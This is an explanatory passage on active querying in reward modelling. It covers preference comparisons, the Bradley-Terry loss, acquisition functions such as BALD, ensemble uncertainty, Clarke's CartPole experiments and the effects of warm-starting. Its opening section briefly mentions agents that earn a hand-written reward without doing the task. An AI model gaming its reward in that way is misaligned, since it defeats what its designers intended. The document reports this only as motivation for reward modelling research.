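# Why active querying of a reward model can fail: retraining, batch size, easy rewards and unrepresentative trajectories

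## What is active reward modelling, and how could it save labels?

Reward modelling is a method for training an agent on a task whose goal nobody can write down precisely. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, which gives the agent a number after each action, and the agent learns to maximise the total. A computer game's score can serve as the reward, but tasks like scrambling an egg have no built-in score, and a hand-written approximation often leads to behaviour that earns the reward without doing the task. In reward modelling, a person compares two short samples of the agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network, the reward model, learns from many such comparisons to score behaviour, and the agent then trains to maximise that score.

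Human comparisons take time and money. *Active* reward modelling aims to reduce the number needed by choosing which pairs the person sees, usually pairs on which the reward model is uncertain. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, combined reward modelling with deep networks and a simple form of active choice, but the active choice had mixed results. Clarke (2019), in *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a small and unrefereed Oxford master's thesis, tested seven explanations for those results. Both sets of experiments are now dated, since they use simulated robots, Atari games and toy environments. But the loop and formulas they use are still the plainest introduction to the subject. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how the same approach, applied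 to written responses instead of behaviour, became decisive in training language models.

### The loop

1. The agent acts in its environment, and the system stores what happened.
2. The system cuts short segments, called clips, out of the stored behaviour and puts them together in pairs. One such pair is a query.
3. An annotator watches both clips and says which is better, or that they are equally good.
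4. The reward model trains on all the comparisons collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the reward model's scores. Its behaviour changes, and it supplies new material for the next round.

In the 2017 system these processes ran at the same time. Clarke instead ran them in strict rounds, training the reward model and then the agent to convergence each time, which is slower but makes it easier to see what went wrong.

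In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, clips lasted one to two seconds, and contractors took three to five seconds to answer an average query. Each task needed several hundred to several thousand queries, or roughly 30 minutes to five hours of human time. This is much less than scoring every action would take, since people gave feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions. But it is still a lot of work for a simple Atari game, and a method that needs thousands of answers there may not scale to harder tasks.

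Many experiments replace the person with a synthetic annotator, a program with access to the true reward function, which the agent never sees. The program always picks the clip with the higher true total reward, so it never makes a mistake. Its labels are fast and free, and researchers can use the true reward function to measure exactly how well the agent ends up doing.

### From comparisons to a reward

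The annotator only ever says "this one". To get from there to a numerical reward, one needs an assumption about how rewards produce choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, a close relative of the Elo ratings in chess. Write $\hat r(s_t, a_t)$ for the reward model's score of action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, and $\hat R(\sigma)$ for the sum of these scores over a clip $\sigma$. The predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 to clip 2 is then

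$$\hat P(\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2) = \frac{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1)}{\exp \hat R(\sigma^1) + \exp \hat R(\sigma^2)} = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(\hat R(\sigma^2)-\hat R(\sigma^1)\right)}.$$

Only the difference between the totals matters. Training adjusts the network to make the annotator's actual answers probable, by minimising the cross-entropy loss

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \left[\mu \log \hat P + (1-\mu)\log(1-\hat P)\right],$$

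where the sum runs over all labelled queries and $\hat P$ is short for the predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip 1. The label $\mu$ is 1 if the annotator chose clip 1, 0 for clip 2 and 0.5 for a tie.

Suppose each clip has three steps. The reward model scores the steps of clip 1 at 0.5, 0.7 and 0.8, a total of 2, and those of clip 2 at 0.1, 0.4 and 0.5, a total of 1. The gap between the totals is 1, so the predicted probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 is $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73. If the annotator does prefer clip 1, the query adds $-\ln 0.73 \approx 0.31$ to the loss. If the annotator prefers clip 2, it adds 1.31. The slope of the loss with respect to the gap is the predicted probability minus the label, which is 1 if the annotator prefers clip 1 and 0 if the annotator prefers clip 2. The expected answer therefore gives a slope of −0.27, so training widens the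 gap, while the surprising answer gives a slope of 0.73, so training narrows it more strongly.

If the gap is 5 instead of 1, the predicted probability is 0.993, and an answer that confirms it gives a gradient with respect to the gap of only 0.007 in size. The annotator spends just as long on the comparison, but the reward model hardly changes. Once the reward model has learned the obvious distinctions, a random choice of queries will include many like this. Active querying is meant to avoid that waste.

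Christiano and colleagues made two adjustments to the basic recipe. First, they normalised the rewards before passing them to the agent. Adding the same constant to every step's reward does not change preferences between clips of equal length, so the comparisons cannot determine the zero point. Second, they assumed that a person answers at random 10% of the time, because people make mistakes at a roughly constant rate, even on easy comparisons. Under that assumption, a predicted probability of 0.73 becomes $0.9 \times 0.73 + 0.05 \approx 0.71$, and no prediction can rise above 0.95, however large the difference in reward.

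### Choosing what to ask

Active learning is much older than reward modelling, and its vocabulary carries over. The *pool* is the set of candidate queries without labels. An *acquisition function* $a(x)$ assigns to each candidate $x$ a score for how useful its label is likely to be, and the system sends the highest-scoring candidate to the annotator:

$$x^* = \arg\max_{x \in \text{pool}} a(x).$$

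The *random baseline* draws queries uniformly from the same pool and gets the same number of labels. Active querying is worthwhile only if it beats this baseline, which takes no extra compute and introduces no systematic errors.

Most acquisition functions need several predictions for each query instead of one. Say that $T$ versions of the reward model, all fitted to the same labels, give probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$ that the annotator will prefer clip 1. (Where these versions come from is the subject of a later paragraph.) Let $\bar p$ be their mean, and let

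$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

be the entropy of a yes-or-no answer, measured in bits. It is 1 for a coin toss and 0 for a certainty. Clarke compared four acquisition functions, which for a two-way comparison take the following form.

- *Predictive entropy* is $h(\bar p)$, the uncertainty of the averaged prediction.
- *Variation ratios* is $1 - \max(\bar p, 1 - \bar p)$, the probability that the more likely answer is wrong.
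- *Standard deviation* is $\sqrt{\frac{1}{T}\sum_i p_i^2 - \bar p^2}$, the spread of the predictions around their mean. The 2017 system ranked queries by the square of this quantity, the variance, which puts them in the same order.
- *BALD*, short for Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, is $h(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_i h(p_i)$, the entropy of the average minus the average of the entropies.

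With only two possible answers, predictive entropy and variation ratios always rank queries identically, since both depend only on how close $\bar p$ is to one half. The real choice is between these two and the functions that look at disagreement. A few cases with two versions of the reward model show the difference:

| Predictions | Predictive entropy (bits) | Variation ratios | Standard deviation | BALD (bits) |
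|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 and 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| 0.99 and 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

Suppose the two versions predict 0.9 and 0.1. Their mean is 0.5, so the predictive entropy is one bit. Each prediction is fairly confident, with an entropy of 0.47 bits, so BALD is $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If both versions predict 0.5 instead, the mean and the predictive entropy are unchanged, but each prediction also has an entropy of one bit, so BALD is zero.

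The gap between the two predictions is the same in the last two rows, so the standard deviation is too. But BALD is nearly twice as high for 0.99 and 0.59, because one version is almost certain there and a contrary answer would be strong evidence against it.

### Why uncertainty alone is a poor guide

The two 50/50 averages call for different treatment because predictions can be uncertain for different reasons. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from not having seen enough data, and more labels remove it. *Label noise*, also called aleatoric uncertainty, is in the answers themselves. Clarke gives the example of a scrawled digit halfway between a 1 and a 7, where asking for more labels teaches very little about digits. The equivalent in reward modelling is a pair of clips that are about equally good. Even when the reward model is exactly right, Bradley-Terry gives each clip about a 50% chance of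 being preferred, so an acquisition function based on entropy alone will keep selecting the pair.

If one version predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, their predictions about what the annotator wants conflict, and the label will count against one of them. When both predict 0.5, neither answer favours one version over the other.

BALD comes from Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, and its derivation explains why the formula has this property. What one would really like to maximise is the expected drop in uncertainty about the model's parameters $\theta$ once the answer $y$ to query $x$ comes in, given the data $\mathcal D$ so far:

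$$H[\theta \mid \mathcal D] - \mathbb E_{y}\, H[\theta \mid y, x, \mathcal D].$$

Computing this directly is hopeless for a neural network. It would mean updating the model for every candidate query and every possible answer, and then measuring the entropy of a distribution over all the weights. But the expression is the mutual information between the answer and the parameters, and mutual information is symmetric: what the answer reveals about the parameters equals what the parameters would reveal about the answer. So one may swap the roles and write

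$$H[y \mid x, \mathcal D] - \mathbb E_{\theta}\, H[y \mid x, \theta].$$

Each entropy is now that of a single answer with two possible values. The subtracted term is the label noise, the uncertainty that would remain if we knew the parameters. Replacing the expectation over $\theta$ with an average over $T$ versions of the model gives the formula above. Houlsby and colleagues also showed that their method extends to preferences between pairs by treating each pair as a single input to a classifier, so applying it to clips is a small extension.

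Some later systems mistakenly scored queries by the average of the individual entropies, which is the term that BALD subtracts. Kaufmann and colleagues point out that this average measures noise in the human's answers, not epistemic uncertainty. Scoring by it favours the comparisons whose answers are most random, which are also the hardest for a person to make.

Noisy answers can still be useful, though. In *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023) add a rationality parameter $\beta$ to the Bradley-Terry model, so that the probability of choosing the better item is $1/(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$ for a reward gap of $\Delta$. If the gap is 0.2, an annotator with $\beta = 100$ picks the better item practically every time, so the learner finds out which item is better but not by how much. An annotator with $\beta = 1$ picks it about 55% of the time, and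 over many answers the learner can estimate the size of the gap from that frequency. This is consistent with BALD, because the noisy answers are informative when the candidate reward models predict different frequencies. If they all predict the same frequency, the learner has nothing left to learn from that pair.

A synthetic annotator that always picks the higher total produces this kind of noise only when the totals tie. BALD should therefore have a smaller advantage over plain entropy in experiments with such an annotator than it would with people.

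### Where the competing predictions come from

In principle, the $T$ versions of the reward model should be samples from a Bayesian posterior, the distribution over network weights given the labels. Nobody can compute this posterior for a network with millions of weights, so two substitutes are common.

An ensemble is a handful of separate networks. Clarke used five, each with its own random starting weights and random order of training data. In the 2017 system, each network also trained on its own resample of the labels, drawn with replacement. The networks should agree where the labels determine the answer, and elsewhere their random differences lead them to disagree. The case for this method is that its uncertainty estimates have been good in practice, though it is not strictly Bayesian. It requires training several networks instead of one.

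Monte Carlo dropout needs only one network. Dropout switches off a random part of the network on every training pass, and was originally meant to prevent overfitting. *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* (Gal and Ghahramani, 2015) showed that this kind of training can be interpreted as approximate Bayesian inference. Monte Carlo dropout therefore leaves dropout on after training and runs the same query through the network $T$ times. Each pass uses a different random part of the network, and the $T$ results serve as the predictions of an ensemble's members. These results may all stay close to one solution even when the data would support several very different ones. *Deep Ensemble Bayesian Active Learning* (2018) treats this problem, called mode collapse, as a defect of Monte Carlo dropout and uses ensembles to fix it.

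Both methods can mislead when labels are scarce. A network that has learned very little may give nearly the same reward to every clip, and so a probability near 0.5 to every pair. If all members do this, BALD is close to zero on the queries about which the ensemble has learned least, because the formula treats each member's uncertainty as label noise.

When the estimates are good, the savings can be large. In *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017) trained a network with Monte Carlo dropout to recognise handwritten digits, starting from 20 labelled images and acquiring ten more at a time. Averaged over three repetitions, the network reached 5% error after acquiring 835 images with random selection, 695 with standard deviation, 355 with predictive entropy, 335 with BALD and 295 with variation ratios. Standard deviation, which did not do much better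 than random selection, is also the measure the 2017 reward-modelling system used. But the result is weak evidence about that system, because classifying digits into ten classes is very different from comparing pairs of clips.

### How reward modelling differs from labelling images

In the digit experiment, the acquisition function could score every image in a fixed stock. Scoring every candidate soon becomes impractical with clips, because the candidates are pairs and $n$ clips make $n(n-1)/2$ of them. A thousand clips give 499,500 possible queries, and every member of the ensemble has to make a prediction for each one. Clarke therefore used a shortcut that he attributes to the 2017 system. To choose $k$ queries, he drew $10k$ pairs at random and kept the $k$ with the highest scores, so the acquisition function could only pick the best of the pairs drawn. For five labels, this means scoring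 50 pairs, about one in ten thousand of those that a thousand clips make.

Pairs also share clips, so the labels of two pairs can imply the label of a third, which labels of separate images can't do. If the annotator prefers clip A to clip B, and then B to C, we can infer a preference for A over C without asking. If the annotator instead prefers C to B, nothing follows about A and C. A comparison between two new clips, D and E, allows no such inference, even if the reward model is just as uncertain about it. Clarke raised the possibility that disagreement between ensemble members misses this part of a query's value.

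The other big difference is where the pool comes from. Choosing which handwritten digits to label doesn't change which digits exist. In reward modelling, the agent produces the clips and trains on the reward model, so every label has some influence on which queries will be available later. Kaufmann and colleagues note that such a system both shapes the distribution of its data and decides which of the data to label. They also note that the purpose of the reward model is to train an agent, so queries about behaviour the agent will never show are wasted, however uncertain the reward model was about that behaviour.

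The dependence can also work against the learner. An untrained reward model may by chance give low scores to a good part of the environment, so the agent has no reason to go there. The pool then contains no clips from that part for the annotator to label, and the low scores persist.

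## What did experiments find when active querying was compared with random querying?

Results differed between experiments. Christiano and colleagues got mixed results from active querying, and Clarke found no significant gain from it on a much simpler task. In *B-Pref*, a benchmark for learning from preferences, Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) did find an advantage on a simulated four-legged robot. The experiments used different tasks, numbers of labels and ways of filling the pool, so one has to look at the set-ups to make sense of the results.

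### The 2017 comparison

Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of three reward models to choose queries. They drew ten times as many candidate pairs as they needed and had each model predict the annotator's answer to every pair. They then sent the annotator the tenth of the pairs with the highest variance across the three predictions. They called this a crude approximation and said they would ideally rank queries by the expected value of the information in the answer, which they left to future work.

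Three predictions are very few for estimating a variance. If the members' predictions were independent draws from a normal distribution, the standard error of the estimate would be as large as the variance, and with five members it would still be about 70% of the variance. So some of the pairs at the top of such a ranking are there by chance.

To find out what active selection contributed, they reran the system with the same ensemble but chose queries uniformly at random. On the simulated robots, each version got 700 labels from a synthetic annotator, and results were averaged over five runs. On the Atari games, each version got 5,500 labels, and results were averaged over three runs. The paper presents these results as learning curves, and its text doesn't name the tasks where active selection helped or hurt, though it concedes that "in some tasks it actually impairs performance". Clarke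 likewise describes the curves as showing an improvement on some tasks, no significant difference on others, and sometimes a loss.

The result on any single task is weak evidence, because three or five runs are few for a method whose results vary a lot from run to run. Active selection also could do little with the labels given to clips from an untrained agent at the very start, which made up a quarter of the labels on the robot tasks (175 of 700) and 500 of the 5,500 on Atari. Before the first labels arrive, the members of the ensemble differ only in their random starting weights, so their disagreement is unrelated to what the annotator wants.

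A year later, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues went back to random selection in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018). Their system learned nine Atari games from comparisons and expert demonstrations. Three of the six authors had also worked on the 2017 system, which used active querying. Ibarz and colleagues write that they would ideally have selected clips by uncertainty, but that the ensemble's estimates did not improve on uniform sampling and slowed the reward model's updates.

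### A simpler set-up

To find out why active selection had failed to help, Clarke built a set-up in which he could change one part at a time.

1. An untrained agent acts in the environment, and its experience goes into a buffer.
2. The system draws ten times as many pairs of clips from the buffer as it is going to label, and the acquisition function picks the highest-scoring tenth. In the random baseline, chance does the picking.
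3. A synthetic annotator labels the chosen pairs.
4. The reward model, an ensemble of five networks, trains to convergence on all the labels so far. It either continues from its existing weights or starts afresh, depending on the experiment.
5. The system resets the agent and empties the buffer. The agent then trains to convergence on the reward model's scores, and its experience during this training refills the buffer.
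6. The next round begins at step 2.

The agent is a deep Q-network, which learns to estimate how much future reward each action will bring. Training it from scratch in every round takes a lot of computation, but it rules out the possibility that failure came from an agent keeping estimates based on outdated rewards. Starting over also makes the pool more varied, since every agent starts out unskilled and the buffer collects clips from its whole training run.

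The first task was CartPole, a standard test problem in which the agent pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced. An episode ends when the pole tips more than 15 degrees or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre. The usual reward is +1 for every step, so any two clips of equal length would tie. The synthetic annotator therefore used a reward of −1 for a failure and 0 for every other step. A clip with a failure then loses to a clip without one, but two clips without a failure still tie. If one clip in ten contained a failure, only 18% of random pairs would have a winner.

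In the first comparison, Clarke tracked the agent's average return as the number of labels grew, over 40 runs with random querying and 40 with BALD. Performance tended to improve with more labels, but BALD was not significantly better than random querying. He also tried the other three acquisition functions and found no significant differences between the four.

He needed the 40 runs because the results were unstable. Sometimes an agent did worse after its reward model had trained on more labels, even in this simple task. The standard error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so with five runs it would have been almost three times as large. The 2017 ablation used much harder tasks, with five runs per robot task and three per Atari game.

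### Seven possible explanations

Clarke then listed seven things that might have gone wrong in the 2017 system.

1. *Warm start.* The system kept training the same reward model as new labels came in. Early labels then take part in many more training steps than late ones, which could distort the uncertainty estimates.
2. *Query batch size.* The first batch contained 500 queries. Each may have been informative on its own while adding little to the others.
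3. *Acquisition function.* The system only tried the spread of the predictions.
4. *Method of estimating uncertainty.* It only tried an ensemble.
5. *Poor uncertainty estimates in general.* The number of ensemble members or some other setting may be wrong, acquisition functions designed for classification may not suit comparisons, or the code may have a bug.
6. *An easy reward.* If a handful of labels is enough to learn the reward, the job is done before the uncertainty estimates become any good.
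7. *Rare informative behaviour.* If the agent seldom does anything worth asking about, a random draw of candidates may not include it.

He first tested the warm start and the batch size. Retraining from scratch helped both BALD and random querying, and BALD did better when it chose one query at a time instead of ten. He kept both changes when he then tested the acquisition functions and the uncertainty estimates. He used gridworlds, small grids of cells in which the agent has to reach a goal, to study easy rewards and rare behaviour.

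### Other acquisition functions, and dropout

Christiano and colleagues had suspected that their crude measure of uncertainty was at fault, so the natural next step was to try a better one. Clarke compared seven versions of the system on CartPole, running each 20 times. Two used random querying, one with a single reward model and one with an ensemble. Four used an ensemble and chose queries by BALD, standard deviation, predictive entropy or variation ratios. The last used BALD with Monte Carlo dropout instead of an ensemble. He measured how many labels the agent needed for its average return to reach the official threshold for solving CartPole.

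All seven did better than in his earlier tests, mostly because he had since tuned the agent. But he found no significant difference between random and active querying with any acquisition function he used, whether the uncertainty came from an ensemble or from dropout.

Predictive entropy and variation ratios rank comparisons identically, so the experiment effectively tested three acquisition functions, not four. The 20 runs of each amount to 40 runs of the same method, and any difference between their bars is due to chance.

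Those two did not do significantly worse on CartPole, where so many pairs are ties. This is also unexpected because, unlike standard deviation and BALD, they still give a tie the highest possible score after the reward model has learned to predict it.

The choice of acquisition function may not matter much, or CartPole may have been too easy to reveal a difference. In a later experiment, after Clarke had changed how he tested the agents, around 30 labels were enough to solve it. Similar performance on an easy task doesn't show which version would do best on a hard one. Finding no significant difference over 20 runs also doesn't rule out a small advantage. Clarke limits his conclusion to CartPole.

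### A pool full of duplicates

Bad settings or a bug could still have made the uncertainty estimates useless, in which case BALD would have been doing little more than choosing at random. Clarke designed a test for this, Repeated CartPole, which he adapted from an earlier experiment with handwritten digits.

In each round, the system draws 50 candidate pairs as usual, then adds 50 identical copies of one of them to make a pool of 100. It acquires five labels, choosing one pair at a time. After each label, it retrains the reward model from scratch on all the labels so far and scores the pool again before choosing the next pair. The agent trains after the fifth label.

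About half of this pool consists of copies of one pair. Five random draws contain on average about 3.4 different pairs, so random querying wastes roughly a third of its labels. BALD should avoid this waste if its estimates are sound, because once the reward model has trained on the label of one copy, its members should agree about that pair and the scores of all the other copies should drop. If the estimates are unsound, BALD should keep choosing copies and waste as many labels as random querying.

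Over 20 runs, the duplicates did not significantly harm BALD, while random querying performed poorly. Clarke concluded that a bug or a badly chosen setting was unlikely to be seriously impairing the method, and that the standard acquisition functions can work on comparisons. This was the only version of CartPole in which active querying beat random querying.

Exact copies are an easy case, though, because a few lines of code could delete them from the pool and protect random querying just as well. In an ordinary pool, redundant pairs look different but provide the same information, and the test doesn't show whether BALD can recognise them. Clarke also had doubts, because the average BALD score over the pool was higher with the duplicates than without them. He had expected the opposite and took this as a sign that the estimates were poor with so few labels.

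### What a fair baseline needs

Testing random querying with an ensemble is useful, even though random querying makes no use of disagreement, because the ensemble has two functions in an active system. Disagreement among its members guides the choice of queries, and the average of their scores is the reward on which the agent trains. Averaging several networks often gives better predictions than using one, so an active system with five networks could beat a random system with one even if its choice of queries contributed nothing.

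A fair comparison of active and random querying gives both the same ensemble of reward models, so that they differ only in how queries are chosen. Christiano and colleagues made this comparison in 2017. They also tested random querying with a single reward model, and comparing that with random querying that uses an ensemble isolates the effect of averaging.

Early in his project, Clarke noticed that random querying consistently did worse with an ensemble than without one. He ignored the problem for some time, then found that he had forgotten to normalise each member's scores separately before averaging them.

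This matters because the members may score on different scales. A perfect annotator always prefers the better clip, so the loss keeps falling as the predicted gap grows, and the size of a member's scores depends on the details of its training. Suppose one member scores two actions at 10 and 0, while two others score them at 0 and 1. The plain averages are 3.3 and 0.7, so the first member outweighs the other two. If we first rescale each member's scores to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, the first member gives 1 and −1 and the other two give −1 and 1. The averages are then −0.33 and 0.33, so the second action ranks higher, as it does for two of the three members.

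Random querying with an ensemble exposed this bug, because it had the same fault without using active selection. If Clarke had compared active querying only with a single-network baseline, the bug would have looked like evidence against active querying.

He also spent a week on experiments in Acrobot, where the agent has to swing a two-link arm up to a certain height. Some agents solved it after almost no training of the reward model, which he at first dismissed as a fluke. But with some random seeds, an agent could solve Acrobot using a reward model that still had its random starting weights. He had to throw out all his results from that environment, because if an agent can succeed without any labels, its performance doesn't show which labels are useful.

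Clarke doesn't explain how this is possible, but the 2017 paper suggests one way. Christiano and colleagues found that the rule for ending an episode can contain information about the task. An Acrobot episode ends when the arm reaches its target. If an untrained reward model gives every step a negative score, the agent can get a higher total reward by reaching the target quickly. In CartPole an episode ends at failure, so a positive score for every step would teach the agent to keep the pole up. Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing variable-length episodes. A simpler precaution is to include an agent with an untrained reward model as a reference, which Clarke did in his first CartPole comparison.

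His label counts are not comparable between experiments either, because he tuned the agent and later began testing it several times in each round instead of only at the end of its training. The agent only had to reach the threshold once, so the extra tests gave it more chances. Both changes applied to active and random querying alike, so the comparisons within each experiment are still valid.

### A wider comparison

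Lee and colleagues compared six ways of choosing queries. One was uniform random sampling. Two used uncertainty, measured by the variance of predictions across an ensemble in one and by the entropy of a single prediction in the other. The fourth, coverage, ignored the reward model and chose pairs so that every candidate was similar to at least one of them. The last two narrowed the candidates by variance or entropy and then applied coverage.

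Lee and colleagues tested all six methods with PEBBLE, a successor to the 2017 system. A PEBBLE agent first explores without any reward from the annotator, trying to reach as many different states as it can, so that the first queries show varied behaviour. It also keeps learning from old experience, which PEBBLE rescores whenever the reward model changes. The task was to make Quadruped, a simulated four-legged robot, walk. They ran each method ten times and divided the agent's return by that of an agent trained on the true reward.

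Both uncertainty methods did better than the other four. Coverage did no better than uniform sampling and took longer to run, and adding it to an uncertainty method did not help. All six methods used an ensemble of three reward models, so averaging can't explain why the uncertainty methods did better.

One of Lee and colleagues' simulated annotators declared a tie whenever the true rewards of two clips were close. With a budget of 2,000 queries, this annotator declared more ties for the uncertainty methods than for the others. This confirmed the worry that uncertainty would lead the system to ask about evenly matched clips, but the uncertainty methods still produced better agents on this task. Ties can also improve the reward model. If one member of the ensemble predicts a strong preference for the first clip and another predicts a strong preference for the second, a tie corrects both. Christiano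 and colleagues had also remarked that ties are informative as long as they are not too common.

Why did active querying help here and not on CartPole? The two experiments differ in too many ways to single out one cause:

| | CartPole | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | about 30 to solve the task in the later tests | budget of 1,000 or 2,000 |
| Queries chosen at once | 1 | 100 or 200 |
| Reward models in the ensemble | 5 | 3 |
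| True reward | −1 for a failure, otherwise 0 | informative at most steps |
| Pool | the latest agent's training run | all experience, including the initial exploration |

The larger number of labels fits the idea that CartPole's reward was too easy to learn. With a thousand labels, the reward model can develop useful uncertainty estimates and still benefit from them. Batch size doesn't explain the better result on Quadruped, because Clarke found that choosing even ten queries at once made BALD worse, and active querying beat random querying on Quadruped with batches at least ten times as large.

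Lee and colleagues compared the ways of choosing queries on only one of their benchmark's four tasks, Quadruped, and all their annotators were programs. They conclude that the effects of such design decisions vary with the task. Even so, *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) used ensemble disagreement in all its experiments, on the grounds that it reliably led to better policies than the alternatives in the benchmark.

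More recent evidence is less favourable. In *LEMUR*, Adikari, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained agents to balance the wishes of several simulated annotators with conflicting aims. Like PEBBLE, their system starts with an exploration phase, and it draws its queries from the behaviour collected then. They tried choosing queries by entropy, found only a modest gain and stayed with uniform sampling, which is simpler. This was a side experiment in a paper about something else, so it doesn't overturn the Quadruped result, but it suggests that a varied pool is not enough to make active querying worthwhile. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) makes the same comparison in language models.

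The shortcut of scoring only a random batch of candidates has also remained in use. *UBP2* (2026) criticises earlier methods for this because the batch may miss the most informative comparisons. Its method ranks pairs from all of the agent's stored experience and favours those that combine uncertainty with a high predicted reward. Clarke raised the same concern about the 2017 system in 2019, suggesting that its factor of ten might be too small to catch behaviour the agent rarely shows.

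## Should the reward model be retrained from scratch when new labels arrive?

The first possible cause Clarke listed was the warm start. In other active learning work, researchers usually reset the network's weights after each batch of labels and retrain on everything collected so far. Without a reset, the reward model trains much more on early labels than on late ones, and Clarke suspected that this could keep its uncertainty about the late data wrongly high.

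Suppose labelling takes ten rounds. Each round adds a batch of the same size, and the reward model then continues training for $E$ passes over all the labels so far. The first batch gets $10E$ passes and the last gets $E$, so the first batch accounts for 18% of all the training and the last for less than 2%. If the reward model is instead retrained from scratch in round ten, every label gets $E$ passes.

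This could affect the choice of queries. Suppose two members of an ensemble disagree about a pair, putting the probability that the annotator prefers clip 1 at 0.73 and 0.27, which gives a BALD score of 0.16 bits. The annotator prefers clip 1, and both members train on that answer. For simplicity, assume training changes only the predicted reward gap between the two clips, in small steps proportional to the slope of the loss. After a short period of training, the predictions are 0.78 and 0.42, and BALD is still 0.10 bits. Ten times as much training brings them to 0.92 and 0.88, and BALD falls to 0.003 bits. With the shorter training, the system would keep asking about pairs like this one even though the annotator has already answered. The example exaggerates the problem for a reward model that trains to convergence in every round, because training then continues until the model fits the late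 labels well too.

### The 3,000-label buffer

Christiano and colleagues partly addressed this problem in their Atari experiments by training the reward model on only the latest 3,000 labels. They wanted new labels to carry enough weight even when the total became large, because the agent's behaviour changes during training and new labels may therefore come from a different distribution.

By the end of a run with 5,500 labels, the buffer had dropped the first 2,500, including all 500 comparisons of an untrained agent's behaviour. At three to five seconds per answer, those 2,500 labels took two to three and a half hours of human work. They still have some influence on the weights, but later training can overwrite it.

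The labels still in the buffer have also been used unequally in training, since the oldest have been through many loops and the newest through very few. The first 500 labels got extra training while they were in the buffer, because the reward model made 200 passes over them before the agent began to learn. Clarke objected that the method has no clear theoretical justification and no obvious reason to give good uncertainty estimates.

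### Retraining on CartPole

Clarke tested the effect of a warm start on CartPole, with five labels per round. He ran BALD and random querying with and without retraining, 20 times each, and counted the labels needed to solve the task. Retraining reduced the number for both methods. They performed about as well as each other, with or without retraining.

If poor uncertainty estimates had been the main problem, retraining should have helped BALD and made little difference to random querying, which doesn't use them. So the test doesn't show that poor estimates were the cause. Clarke concluded that the warm start may have harmed the estimates, but that retraining may just be better practice, because the finished reward model then gives equal weight to all its labels.

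The test could also have missed a larger benefit of retraining for BALD than for random querying. Detecting one requires comparing the two methods' gains, each of which is a difference between two averages. If all four averages have the same standard error, the standard error of the difference between the gains is twice that of each average. Twenty runs were enough to show that retraining helps, but may not have been enough to show that it helps one method somewhat more. Choosing five queries at once may also have held BALD back, since queries in the same batch can be redundant.

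### Why warm-started networks generalise worse

Since retraining helped even when chance picked the queries, part of the explanation probably has to do with neural networks in general. Ash and Adams (2019), in *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, studied this without any active selection. They trained a classifier to convergence on a random half of a set of images, then trained it on the full set. For comparison, they trained a second classifier on the full set from random weights. These are the percentages of new images that each classifier labelled correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes:

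| Classifier and training algorithm | Random start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| 18-layer ResNet, SGD | 56.2 | 51.7 |
| 18-layer ResNet, Adam | 78.0 | 74.4 |
| Three-layer network, SGD | 39.0 | 37.4 |
| Three-layer network, Adam | 39.4 | 36.1 |
| Logistic regression, SGD | 40.5 | 39.6 |
| Logistic regression, Adam | 33.8 | 33.3 |

The warm-started ResNet fitted the training images just as well but did worse on images it had not seen. Both halves of the data came from the same distribution, so a shift in the data was not the cause. Warm-starting did not significantly harm logistic regression. Its loss is convex, with a single valley, so training should reach the bottom from any starting point. A network's loss has many valleys, and early training can steer the network into one that generalises poorly.

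Even a few passes over the first half of the data left the ResNet worse off, after it had trained on everything, than one trained from scratch. When the data arrived 1,000 images at a time, the gap grew as more came in. Ash and Adams found learning rates and minibatch sizes that closed the gap, but training then took about as long as starting over. The final weights in those cases correlated little with those from the first stage, so the network had apparently lost what it learned there. Penalizing large weights narrowed the gap only slightly.

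Part of the trouble seems to be an imbalance between old and new examples. A warm-started network already predicts the old labels confidently, so they produce tiny gradients, and the new examples dominate training. Ash and Adams therefore proposed a simple fix called shrink-and-perturb. Before each new round of training, it multiplies every weight by a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 and adds a little random noise:

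$$\theta^{\text{new}} = \lambda\,\theta^{\text{old}} + p, \qquad p \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2).$$

In a three-layer reward model with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged) and no bias terms, shrinking all the weights by a factor of 0.6 multiplies every reward by $0.6^3 = 0.216$. The order of any two clips stays the same, but a predicted gap of 5 shrinks to 1.08, and the predicted probability that the annotator prefers the better clip drops from 0.993 to 0.75. For an old label that confirms the prediction, the slope of the loss grows from 0.007 to 0.25 in size. A new pair with a predicted gap of zero has a slope of 0.5 both before and after the shrinking, so its slope goes from about 75 times that of the old pair to about twice.

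In the experiment with 1,000 images at a time, a ResNet with $\lambda = 0.6$ matched the accuracy of one retrained from scratch and trained much faster. Some smaller values of $\lambda$ gave better accuracy than retraining and were still faster. Shrinking only the last layer didn't solve the problem. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking didn't solve it either, and it destroyed much of what the network had learned.

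These results are only a rough guide to CartPole, where a reward model learns from tens of labels rather than thousands of images. Ash and Adams also found that a warm start often helps when labels are scarce. But their network had first trained on a different, larger set of images, which taught it much more than a reward model can learn from its first five comparisons.

### Does the gap last?

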